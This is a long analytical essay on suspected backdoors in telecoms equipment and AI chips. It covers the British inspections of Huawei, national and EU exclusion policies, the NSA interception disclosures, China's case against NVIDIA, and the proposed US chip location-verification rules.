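Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a name that arrives over the network. The sender states how long the name is, and the program copies that many bytes without checking that they fit. An attacker can send 80 bytes, and the last 16 will overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. If the overwritten data includes the address of the next instruction, the attacker can take control of the device.

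A tired programmer could forget the check, or an intelligence agency could ask a programmer to leave it out, and the code would be the same. Someone reading the code cannot tell whether the omission was deliberate or whether others were told how to exploit it. Darroch's review reflected this limit when it concluded that the flaws found by 2013 "could be explained" as genuine mistakes.

A case from 2019 shows how hard intent can be to judge. The centre found critical flaws in Huawei equipment for fixed broadband lines, and Huawei repaired them on time. But the repair added a command that switched off a whole layer of protective checks, which might well have looked like sabotage to someone who suspected it. The HCSEC Oversight Board attributed the command to poor repair procedures and a "complete lack of security awareness". That is plausible given Huawei's record, but the same record would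 also have made it easier for a saboteur at Huawei to pass off deliberate changes as mistakes.

The history of the code would be better evidence of intent, because it could show who removed a check, when, and on whose instructions. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace each binary to the code and the programmers behind it, but Huawei's record-keeping was too poor. Its bad engineering therefore created hundreds of flaws that looked accidental and also obscured the evidence that might have shown one of them was deliberate.

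A state can also exploit accidental flaws. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The centre normally told Huawei's headquarters about a flaw at the same time as it told the NCSC and the operators. In at least one serious case in 2019, before these rules existed, Huawei did not receive the full details until Britain had had time to protect its networks.

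### Five public allegations

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found hidden backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy, including home routers. The report drew on Vodafone's internal security documents from 2009 and 2011. Vodafone confirmed that there had been security flaws but said the supposed backdoor was Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a device remotely. Huawei had failed to remove it after development, and Vodafone said nobody could have reached it from the internet. Huawei called the flaws mistakes and said it had fixed them at the time.

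Huawei's behaviour is more worrying than the flaw. According to the documents, Huawei said it had removed Telnet, Vodafone's testers found it again, and Huawei then argued that it needed the function for manufacturing. That fits a stubborn supplier better than a spy, because a spy would have hidden a backdoor somewhere less obvious.

In April 2021 the newspaper de Volkskrant described a confidential report that the consultancy Capgemini had written in 2010 for KPN, a Dutch operator. Capgemini had found that Huawei employees, including some in China, could listen to calls on KPN's mobile network and see which numbers the Dutch authorities were tapping. KPN said it had never found that Huawei had taken customer data, and Huawei denied any unauthorised access. The report is good evidence that Huawei could have spied on KPN's customers through its staff's access, without needing a backdoor, but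 not that it did.

Le Monde reported in January 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the building, and Huawei had supplied much of its computing equipment. Chinese and African Union officials denied the report, and Huawei said that any leak had not come from its products. The African Union's denial is weak evidence, since it depends on Chinese support and has reason to avoid a quarrel. But Le Monde relied on unnamed sources, and no public evidence identifies the device that sent the data. Even if the transfers took place, someone other than Huawei could have arranged them.

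In February 2020 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the lawful-interception functions in its equipment, and had been able to do so since at least 2009. Huawei replied that only operators control these functions. The officials gave no example of Huawei using this access, and the evidence remained classified. Washington had shared it with Britain in late 2019, but British officials evidently did not find it decisive, since Britain still allowed Huawei a limited role in January 2020.

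In the most serious allegation, Bloomberg reported in December 2021 that Australian intelligence had discovered an attack on the country's telecoms system in 2012. An apparently normal Huawei software update reportedly contained code that recorded traffic, sent it to China and deleted itself after a few days. Chinese intelligence had reportedly infiltrated the technicians who maintained the equipment. Bloomberg spoke to nearly two dozen former security officials, not all of whom confirmed every detail, and found no evidence that Huawei's leaders knew. Huawei rejected the story and said there was no tangible proof.

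The Australian story is harder to dismiss than a single leak because it has so many sources, but nobody has published the code. If the story is true, the update contained a real backdoor, and the technicians could have installed it without the company's management. Inspectors in Banbury could have found Vodafone's Telnet problem, but they would have had little chance of finding a rogue update that never passed through their office, or of learning from source code what KPN allowed Huawei's staff to do.

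### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a chance *p* that a product contains a backdoor, and that a test would catch the backdoor with chance *d*. For simplicity, suppose too that the test never raises a false alarm. A clean result can then occur in two ways. Either the product has no backdoor, with probability 1 − *p*, or it has one that the test missed, with probability *p*(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *pd*. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is

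*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Take 1,000 products and let *p* be 20 per cent, so that 200 of them have backdoors. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for Huawei:

| Evidence | Backdoors caught | Backdoors missed | Products that look clean | Chance of a backdoor in one of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's denial | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Test with *d* = 30% | 60 | 140 | 940 | About 15% |
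| Test with *d* = 90% | 180 | 20 | 820 | About 2.4% |

A denial that any vendor would make, such as the exporter's promise about its chips, is equivalent to a test with *d* = 0. The weak test is only slightly more useful, while the strong one removes most of the suspicion. An official who learns that a test found nothing therefore also needs to know how good the test was. The Swiss police inquiries into Crypto AG ended without proof, even though many of the company's machines were rigged.

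The board's reports of 2018 to 2021 do not estimate *d* for the centre. The centre's long list of discoveries suggests that *d* was fairly high for ordinary mistakes, but it was probably lower for flaws disguised by an expert.

The problem of matching builds reduces *d* further. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of the backdoors in the code they read, but a backdoored device has only a 50 per cent chance of running that code, *d* falls to 45 per cent. The chance of a backdoor after a clean result then rises from 2.4 per cent to about 12 per cent. The 50 per cent figure may itself be too high, because a vendor with something to hide would try to show inspectors different code.

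A test result also becomes less reliable once the equipment is updated. Suppose the strong test has reduced the chance of a backdoor to 2.4 per cent, and a later update has a separate 5 per cent chance of adding one. Unless someone inspects the update too, the chance of a backdoor after it is 1 − (0.976 × 0.95), or about 7 per cent.

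## How far the exclusions have held and spread

The United States, Australia, Britain and Sweden have not readmitted Huawei or ZTE to their 5G networks since the decisions of 2018 to 2020. India began requiring operators to buy from government-approved "trusted sources" in 2021, which in practice kept both companies out of its 5G networks, and Canada announced a ban in May 2022.

According to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*, reviews by the European Commission and others found that only 10 or 11 of the EU's 27 member states had adopted concrete legal measures against high-risk vendors. Many of the rest had unused general powers or bills they had not passed.

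### Germany's partial removal

Germany accepted much of the case against Huawei, but acting on it would have been expensive. Strand Consult, a Danish telecoms consultancy, estimated in 2022 that Huawei had supplied 59 per cent of the country's 5G radio network.

In July 2024 Germany's interior minister, Nancy Faeser, announced agreements in which Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica promised to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. They must also replace the two companies' software for managing the radio and transport networks by the end of 2029. The antennas and much of the other hardware can stay.

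Management software sends commands and updates to thousands of base stations, so replacing it removes the easiest way for a vendor to interfere with all of them at once. But the base stations will still run firmware that Huawei writes and updates. Germany has reduced its exposure at a fraction of the cost of a full ban. Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further on 6G, saying in November 2025 that Germany would allow no Chinese components in that network.

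### The plan to designate countries

The EU's 5G toolbox of 2020 only made recommendations. On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed binding rules as part of a revised Cybersecurity Act. They would cover 18 critical sectors, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, and Armangau (2026) reports that data centres and cloud services fall within their scope. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes a procedure with roughly five steps:

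1. The Commission or at least three member states ask national cybersecurity authorities to assess a supply chain. The authorities have six months to identify its key assets, the likely attackers and the weaknesses. If the threat is urgent, the Commission can do the assessment itself.
2. The Commission examines whether a foreign country poses a "serious and structural non-technical risk", and may designate it.
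3. It identifies the key assets that need protection, taking into account how sensitive they are and how few companies supply them.
4. It maps the suppliers of those assets and lists the high-risk ones, meaning companies established in a designated country or controlled from one.
5. It prohibits certain types of organisation from using the listed suppliers' components in key assets, and sets a period for removing them.

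For step 2, the Commission would consider whether the country makes companies report software and hardware flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. It would also look for independent courts and democratic controls, and for evidence of cyber attacks by groups operating from the country. China's 2021 rule on reporting flaws within two days fits the first criterion closely. That criterion is limited to reporting before known exploitation, probably because the EU's own Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers report flaws that attackers are already using.

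None of these criteria concerns a fault in a product. A listed supplier also could not hold an EU cybersecurity certificate, and authorities would have to withdraw any it already had, however well the product had performed in testing.

Mobile networks would face the strictest treatment. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), operators would have at most 36 months from publication of the supplier list to remove the listed companies' components from their key assets. In other sectors, the Commission would first have to complete an assessment, and could then choose milder measures than a ban, such as disabling remote access, prohibiting data transfers abroad or having a third party test the equipment.

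### What the member states objected to

Governments broadly supported the proposal's aims but not the powers it gave the Commission. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report from May, records requests for clearer methods of identifying key assets and high-risk suppliers. Several governments asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had chosen a proper legal basis. Tar's *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (2026) reported that by July many governments wanted more say over which countries and suppliers the EU would designate. A draft from the governments would let the 36-month deadline vary with the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky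 suppliers from 5G*.

China also objected, asking the EU at a World Trade Organization meeting in June to delete or substantially amend the provisions on countries and high-risk suppliers. Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), from Chinese state media, calls non-technical risk an arbitrary test that would let regulators exclude companies because of where they come from.

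At the end of November the member states reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Politico report that they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators could still ban individual companies' equipment, and would consider the risks from foreign countries when assessing each sector. The Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis criticised the decision, while the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed it.

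If the report is right, the governments gave way on naming China in public but not on whether Huawei is safe. The change still matters to suppliers, because officials would now have to make a case against the company itself. Under the original plan, a company's home country could have made it high-risk automatically.

### Elisa Eesti and the limits of general suspicion

A dispute at the EU's Court of Justice concerns how strong that case must be. Elisa Eesti, one of Estonia's three nationwide mobile operators, bought its core network from Ericsson and Nokia and its radio network from Huawei. In 2022 it applied for permission to use the Huawei equipment, as Estonian law requires. The regulator granted only temporary permits, mainly because Huawei had made the equipment rather than because of any particular feature of it.

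Estonia judges a manufacturer by 12 criteria. Just Security lists four that count against Huawei, all about its home country: whether that country respects democracy and human rights, behaves aggressively in cyberspace, has attacked EU members, and can give companies orders without independent judicial control. Elisa Eesti argued in court that the authorities had not shown that a risk existed, how likely it was or what damage it might do.

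On 19 March 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta concluded that EU member states may exclude equipment because its manufacturer threatens their national security, but not on the basis of "a general suspicion". She also said that courts must be able to review whether the measure is proportionate. Her opinion, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), does not bind the judges.

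According to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026), the Advocate General thinks officials assessing risk should consider what the equipment will be used for, whether the risks from the manufacturer's home state extend to the manufacturer, and whether those risks extend in turn to the particular hardware and software.

An authority could probably meet the last of these requirements without finding a technical flaw. For a base station, it might show that Huawei can change the software remotely and that the station handles unencrypted traffic. The same argument would fail for a metal mast. Ćapeta's test would therefore mainly stop governments from banning a company's harmless products along with its sensitive ones.

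She also thought that operators would not normally be entitled to compensation, because Estonia had restricted the use of the equipment without taking it away. Elisa Eesti could use its Huawei equipment in the 5G network until the end of 2025 and in older networks until the end of 2029. A national court could still award compensation if the burden was disproportionately heavy.

The Court had not ruled by July 2026, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*. Ćapeta wrote that each member state alone decides what its security requires. The law firm notes that this view helps Estonia defend its own exclusion but also supports the governments that doubt the EU's power to impose one.

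### The American list grows

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, keeps a *Covered List* of equipment and services judged a national security risk. It published the first version in March 2021, covering products from Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The FCC adds products when Congress or a national security body has determined that they are dangerous, and does not test them itself.

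In November 2022 the FCC stopped approving new equipment from these companies, although the rules for Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua depended partly on how customers would use it. A radio device generally needs FCC approval before anyone can sell it in the United States, so this was close to a ban on new models. Models that already had approval stayed on the market, but the FCC extended its restrictions to older Huawei and ZTE models in June 2026.

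A vote in July 2026 concerned devices that contain key parts from listed firms. An American-branded device may connect to the mobile network through a module with its own processor and firmware, and whoever writes that firmware may be able to update it. A rule based only on the device's brand would not cover such a module. A rule about components is harder to enforce because the seller has to know who made each important part.

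The list has also expanded beyond named Chinese companies. Congress had ordered the Chinese drone maker DJI added automatically unless a security agency completed an audit within a year, and none did. In December 2025 the FCC added new drones and critical drone components from every foreign country, and in March 2026 it added new consumer routers made abroad, with exemptions in both cases. These measures are weaker evidence of distrust of China than the earlier ones because they cover products from allies and also protect American manufacturers and reduce dependence on imports in general.

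### Who pays for removal

Removing equipment that already works has been the slowest part of the exclusions. In December 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion to reimburse small American carriers for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC approved claims of almost $5 billion, so it could initially pay each carrier only about 40 per cent of its claim. Many carriers said they could not finish the work without the rest, and some rural networks kept using the equipment in the meantime. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024.

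European operators disagree with the Commission about what a ban would cost them. *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimated €40 billion, about four times the Commission's figure. Each side has an interest in the estimate it gave.

The gap between the cost estimates is large enough to change the decision under the simple rule for exclusion, which favours a ban when the chance of successful interference is greater than the cost of the ban divided by the loss from interference. If the loss would be €500 billion, a figure invented for illustration, the threshold is 2 per cent when the ban costs €10 billion and 8 per cent when it costs €40 billion. Two officials who both put the chance of interference at 5 per cent would disagree about the ban if one believed the lower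 cost estimate and the other believed the higher one.

Courts may shift some of the cost to governments. In June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay the operator TDC NET about $12 million in damages for removing Huawei equipment, because it considered that the removal went beyond regulation (Xu 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). Governments that have to pay compensation will want to be surer of the risk before ordering a removal.

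### Cameras, buses and solar inverters

Suspicion has spread to products that few people thought of as telecoms equipment in 2018, and technical findings support some of it.

In March 2017 a security researcher using the name Montecrypto disclosed a flaw in many Hikvision cameras. Anyone who could reach a camera over the network could gain administrator access by adding a fixed string of characters to its web address. They could then watch the video or download a file containing the users' passwords. The US Department of Homeland Security gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Hikvision called it a vulnerability and issued fixes.

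Somebody must have deliberately written the code that accepted this string, but programmers often build shortcuts for testing and then fail to remove them. The published evidence does not show whether this was one of those shortcuts or a backdoor. In November 2022, Britain told government departments to stop installing cameras on sensitive sites if the manufacturer was subject to China's intelligence law, a rule that applied whether or not the cameras contained a backdoor.

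Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, ran a more direct test in 2025. It drove two electric buses, one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and one from the Dutch company VDL, into a mine where rock blocked outside signals, and examined how they communicated. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely. Ruter also found that the Yutong bus's cameras were not connected to the internet.

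Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had misused its access, and remote updating is an ordinary function of modern vehicles. Ruter kept the buses, but it set stricter security requirements for future purchases and worked on ways to block outside signals. The test identified a specific risk that Ruter could control, which a judgement about Chinese law could not have done.

The United States chose exclusion instead, and a January 2025 Commerce Department rule bans Chinese and Russian software for connecting cars from model year 2027 and the related hardware from model year 2030. The EU's newer toolbox for technology supply chains includes a risk assessment for connected vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *EU launches ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox*, but the toolbox's measures are recommendations.

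The evidence on solar inverters is more mixed. Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses, and many connect to their manufacturers over the internet. PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers* notes that Chinese companies have recently supplied most of the EU's inverters. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not identify the manufacturers, and nobody has released the devices for others to examine.

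Two months earlier the security company Forescout had published 46 new vulnerabilities in the products and online services of three inverter makers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some would have let an attacker take over inverters. The first two makers are Chinese, but SMA is German, so a ban on Chinese inverters would not have removed its flaws. Lithuania instead passed a law in November 2024 that blocks remote access from China to larger solar, wind and battery installations.

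### Governments that kept buying

Spain has treated Huawei mainly as an ordinary supplier. In 2025 it emerged that the interior ministry had awarded contracts worth about €12 million for Huawei servers to store recordings from court-ordered wiretaps. The chairmen of both US congressional intelligence committees asked the US government to review what it shared with Spain. The Spanish government replied that the system was isolated and met its security standards. Isolation matters because a spy would need a way to get the recordings out, but outsiders cannot check whether the system is isolated. Weeks later Spain cancelled a separate €10 million contract that would have put Huawei equipment in a network for universities and research centres, citing its digital strategy and strategic autonomy.

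Hungary's reasons were more openly economic. Huawei opened a large supply centre near Budapest in 2009, and Viktor Orbán's governments courted Chinese investment in technology, batteries and cars. Ministers said they would not discriminate against companies by country of origin. Hungary's membership of NATO and the EU was not enough to make it exclude Huawei.

In much of Africa, Huawei was already the main supplier when the American campaign began. By a common estimate, it built about 70 per cent of the continent's 4G networks, often with loans from Chinese state banks. An operator that left Huawei would have had to replace both the equipment and the financing. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, said in 2019 that his country could not let a quarrel between the United States and China hold back its economy. That year the African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei,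 16 months after Le Monde reported nightly data transfers from the Union's headquarters.

Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, conceded in 2019 that there might be some spying through Huawei equipment, but asked what there was to spy on in Malaysia. He may have underestimated the potential loss, because a vendor that can spy on a network may also be able to shut it down. Malaysia's first 5G network used Ericsson equipment, but in 2025 U Mobile, the company building the second, chose Huawei and ZTE.

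Vietnam had more reason to worry because it disputes islands and waters with China, and its operators had avoided Huawei for 5G without a formal ban. Reuters reported in 2025 that ZTE had won 5G contracts there and that a group including Huawei had won a $23 million one that April, shortly after the United States announced high tariffs on Vietnamese goods. The timing suggests relations with the United States affected the decision, though price could also explain it.

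In 2021 Brazil compromised by letting commercial operators use Huawei equipment but requiring a separate, more secure network for the federal government. Britain had earlier attempted a similar separation within a single network by keeping Huawei away from sensitive functions.

### What predicts exclusion

Four explanations are common: alliance with the United States, fear of China, the cost of replacement, and existing dependence on Huawei. Each of them fails in at least one of these cases:

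| State | Treaty ally of the US | Serious dispute with China | Earlier reliance on Huawei | Result for 5G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes, mainly political | Some, in 4G radio | Excluded |
| India | No | Yes, deadly border clash in 2020 | Considerable | Excluded in practice |
| Germany | Yes | No | High | Partial removal |
| Hungary | Yes | No | Considerable | Kept buying |
| Vietnam | No | Yes, at sea | Low in 5G | Began buying in 2025 |
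| United Arab Emirates | No | No | High | Kept buying |

An American alliance cannot explain the decisions of India or Hungary, and fear of China cannot explain Vietnam's. Dependence on Chinese equipment seems to affect how quickly and fully states remove it more than their initial judgement, as in Germany. India is the main exception, since it acted despite such dependence, but after 20 of its soldiers had died in the border clash. The clearest exclusions in the table come from states that had a serious dispute with China and either an American alliance or a recent shock. Six chosen cases are not enough to separate these causes, particularly since American allies also tend to be richer and to receive more American intelligence about China.

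A buyer can reconsider Chinese equipment without changing its opinion of it, as happened in the United Arab Emirates. In December 2021 the country suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, a deal that American concerns about Huawei had helped to delay, and its telecom operators kept their Chinese equipment. Two years later the Emirati AI company G42 told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, to protect its relationship with American partners. G42 needed advanced American chips and could not be sure of getting them while it worked closely with Chinese suppliers.

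## Why China came to suspect American AI chips

The argument that kept Huawei out of 5G networks also applies to American suppliers. In 2025 China's internet regulator used it against NVIDIA, with China now as the host state, the United States as the exporter state and NVIDIA as the vendor. Unlike Huawei's critics, Beijing could cite published documents describing how the exporter state had tampered with equipment on its way to foreign buyers.

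### What the Snowden documents showed

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret files. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published one of them, an article that an NSA manager had written for colleagues in June 2010. The manager described how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repacked them and sent them on. A photograph showed staff opening a Cisco box. In one case an implant in equipment for Syria's state telecoms company connected to the NSA months after delivery and gave the agency access to the network.

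Cisco's chief executive protested to President Obama, and the company later offered to ship sensitive orders to decoy addresses. The NSA had needed access to the parcel but no help from Cisco, so a buyer who rightly trusted Cisco could still have received a rigged router. The possibility of such interception is also a reason to question the claim that every delivered AI chip matches the design the vendor showed.

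Citing other files, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in March 2014 that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, read executives' email and copied source code. The agency was looking for links between Huawei and the Chinese army, though the published files do not show what it found. It also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's products so that it could spy on foreign networks that used them.

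A third disclosure, in September 2013, more closely resembled the Crypto AG operation. It revealed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme to influence the designs of commercial products, sometimes covertly, to make them easier to exploit. Newspapers did not name the companies involved.

These files all date from 2013 or earlier, and none concerns NVIDIA. They are good evidence of what the NSA was willing to do, but weak evidence about any particular AI chip. Still, nobody has published evidence as direct about Beijing's use of Huawei's products.

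China reacted partly by changing what its government bought. Reuters reported in 2015 that Cisco had 60 products on the central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. The list grew by more than 2,000 products over those two years, almost all of them Chinese. Fear of American spying and a desire to support Chinese manufacturers both led the government to buy Chinese products, so it is hard to separate the two motives in this case and in the later ones.

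### The restriction on Micron

In 2020, China set up a formal system for reviewing the security of technology products. Micron, which makes memory chips, was the first American chipmaker to go through it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, opened the review on 31 March 2023 and failed Micron on 21 May. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and private companies outside that category became wary too.

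The CAC announced that it had found "relatively serious" security problems but never described them. Micron told investors that the decision put about half of its sales to customers based in China at risk. The review came after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China in October 2022 and blacklisted Micron's Chinese competitor YMTC that December. Micron's products were easy to replace, because Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea sold similar ones. This made Micron a convenient target for retaliation, though that doesn't prove the security problems were invented.

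### The summons over the H20

The H20 is a weaker AI chip that NVIDIA designed to meet American limits on exports to China. Washington blocked it anyway in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow sales again. By then American politicians were discussing how to locate chips after export. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported on 15 May that eight members of the House had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies such as NVIDIA to equip a chip with location-verification technology before exporting it. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the same idea.

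China's Ministry of State Security warned on 21 July that foreign chips might contain backdoors planted during design or manufacture, and suggested using domestic chips in positions that handle secrets. Ten days later the CAC summoned NVIDIA and told it to explain "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material. In its public statement, the CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and revelations by unnamed American AI experts about NVIDIA's technology.

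English translations differ on what the experts had revealed. In Geopolitechs's translation, NVIDIA's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely "are already mature". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that says the experts revealed that the chips "have location tracking". Geopolitechs's translation is closer to the Chinese and makes a smaller claim, since NVIDIA could have mature technology for these functions without having put it in the H20.

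The CAC may have been drawing on the plans of Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who helped write the House bill. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* describes an early plan of his that might stop chips from starting in a restricted country. Foster told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips already existed, but he did not say the same about disabling them. If he was the regulator's source, it reported his claim about tracking accurately but overstated what he had said about shutdown.

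NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control, and it repeated this at greater length on 5 August. Any vendor would make such a denial, so it hardly changes the likelihood that a backdoor exists, as the Huawei inspections showed. On 1 August the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called for "convincing security proofs" but did not explain what would count as one.

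The CAC has not published a test report, a sample of suspicious code or the names of the experts, and NVIDIA has not published the material it submitted. Outsiders therefore know less about this dispute than about Huawei in Britain, where inspectors described hundreds of faults in detail. The regulator may have had secret evidence, but its public case against the H20 consisted of a bill that had not passed and a remark about what was technically possible.

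### What China told its companies to buy

A summons itself carries no penalty, and fines for this kind of offence reach only 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The pressure on NVIDIA came from mostly unpublished government guidance to its customers.

Bloomberg reported on 12 August 2025 that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones or cancel plans to buy them.

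The policy then loosened for a while. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell China its more powerful H200. Reuters later reported that Chinese customs officers were turning the chip away, then two weeks after that reported that Beijing had approved a first batch. By December 2026 NVIDIA had stopped selling the H200 in China and was telling investors to expect no revenue from the country, according to Faisal, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion the previous quarter.

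### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records. An earlier text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), defined a "chip security mechanism" so loosely that almost any hardware, software or physical measure would qualify. The revised version adds examples. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), exporters might have to use on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A legal attestation is a company's signed statement about its chips and is unrelated to the attestation that a chip performs.

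Rehman compares the revised deadlines, all counted from the date the bill becomes law, with those of May 2025:

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Secretary requires a mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | One year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the study supports them | Secretary must require them | Secretary may require them, within two more years |

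If the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. A host state buying chips today would have to guess what those mechanisms will be.

The reporting rule could cause problems for a cautious host. Someone would have to inform the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Suppose the health ministry with 1,000 accelerators cuts them off from outside networks to protect patient records. If the mechanism relied on messages from the chips, confirmation would fail, and the ministry's precaution would look like smuggling to officials in Washington. An on-site audit would avoid this, but the ministry would have to let foreign auditors into the building.

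The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott, the Senate banking chairman, had backed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure's chances were good, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

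Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If both bills pass, the chips with the new mechanisms will mostly be in other countries. Beijing raised the strongest objection to location verification, but data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf would be subject to it.

### Foster's account of what NVIDIA told him

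The chip industry opposed the Chip Security Act partly on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA had said otherwise in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled its representatives reacting in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

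NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster is a cosponsor and benefits if the bill looks practical, so his word alone would not settle the matter. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on H100 chips. That makes his account plausible. The association could still be right that nobody has tried such a system across the world's data centres.

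What NVIDIA reportedly told Foster differs from what its association told the public, which gives China a small reason to discount the company's assurances. The difference is not evidence of a backdoor, because an engineer who says a function would be easy to add has not admitted to adding it. A better reason for concern is that Foster intends to propose requiring a licence for advanced chips to operate, which someone would verify before a chip could connect. If Washington could withhold that licence, the requirement would be a fully disclosed form of remote shutdown.

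### How a chip can prove where it is

Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* expects location verification to rely on attestation, which advanced chips already support. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method, in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply.

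Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply to a server's message arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone out and back in that time, so the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres away. For example, if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres. A reply over fibre from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres away, would take at least 19 milliseconds.

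Indirect routes and busy equipment slow the reply, so the chip seems farther away than it is. A smuggler can't make the signal travel faster than light, but could extract the chip's secret key and have a computer in Malaysia reply in its place.

Several landmark servers can narrow the area down. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, thinks the method can be accurate to about 20 miles at best. An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to move the estimate that far. The method cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, and it cannot show who is using a chip, such as a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia over the internet.

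CSET concluded that location checks would help American enforcement by raising smugglers' costs and generating leads, which it wants physical inspections to follow up. It also concluded that the checks' "significant shortcomings" had received too little attention. These weaknesses ought to reassure a host state a little. A timing check reveals that a particular chip is switched on and roughly which city it is in. For most civilian data centres that is no secret, but revealing it could do more harm to a military site.

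### What NVIDIA's own software reports

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring software, collects much more than a location. According to Converge Digest, it sends NVIDIA's cloud readings on utilisation, power, temperature, memory bandwidth, memory errors, the state of the links between chips and signs of failing hardware. The customer sees the results on a dashboard, sorted by site.

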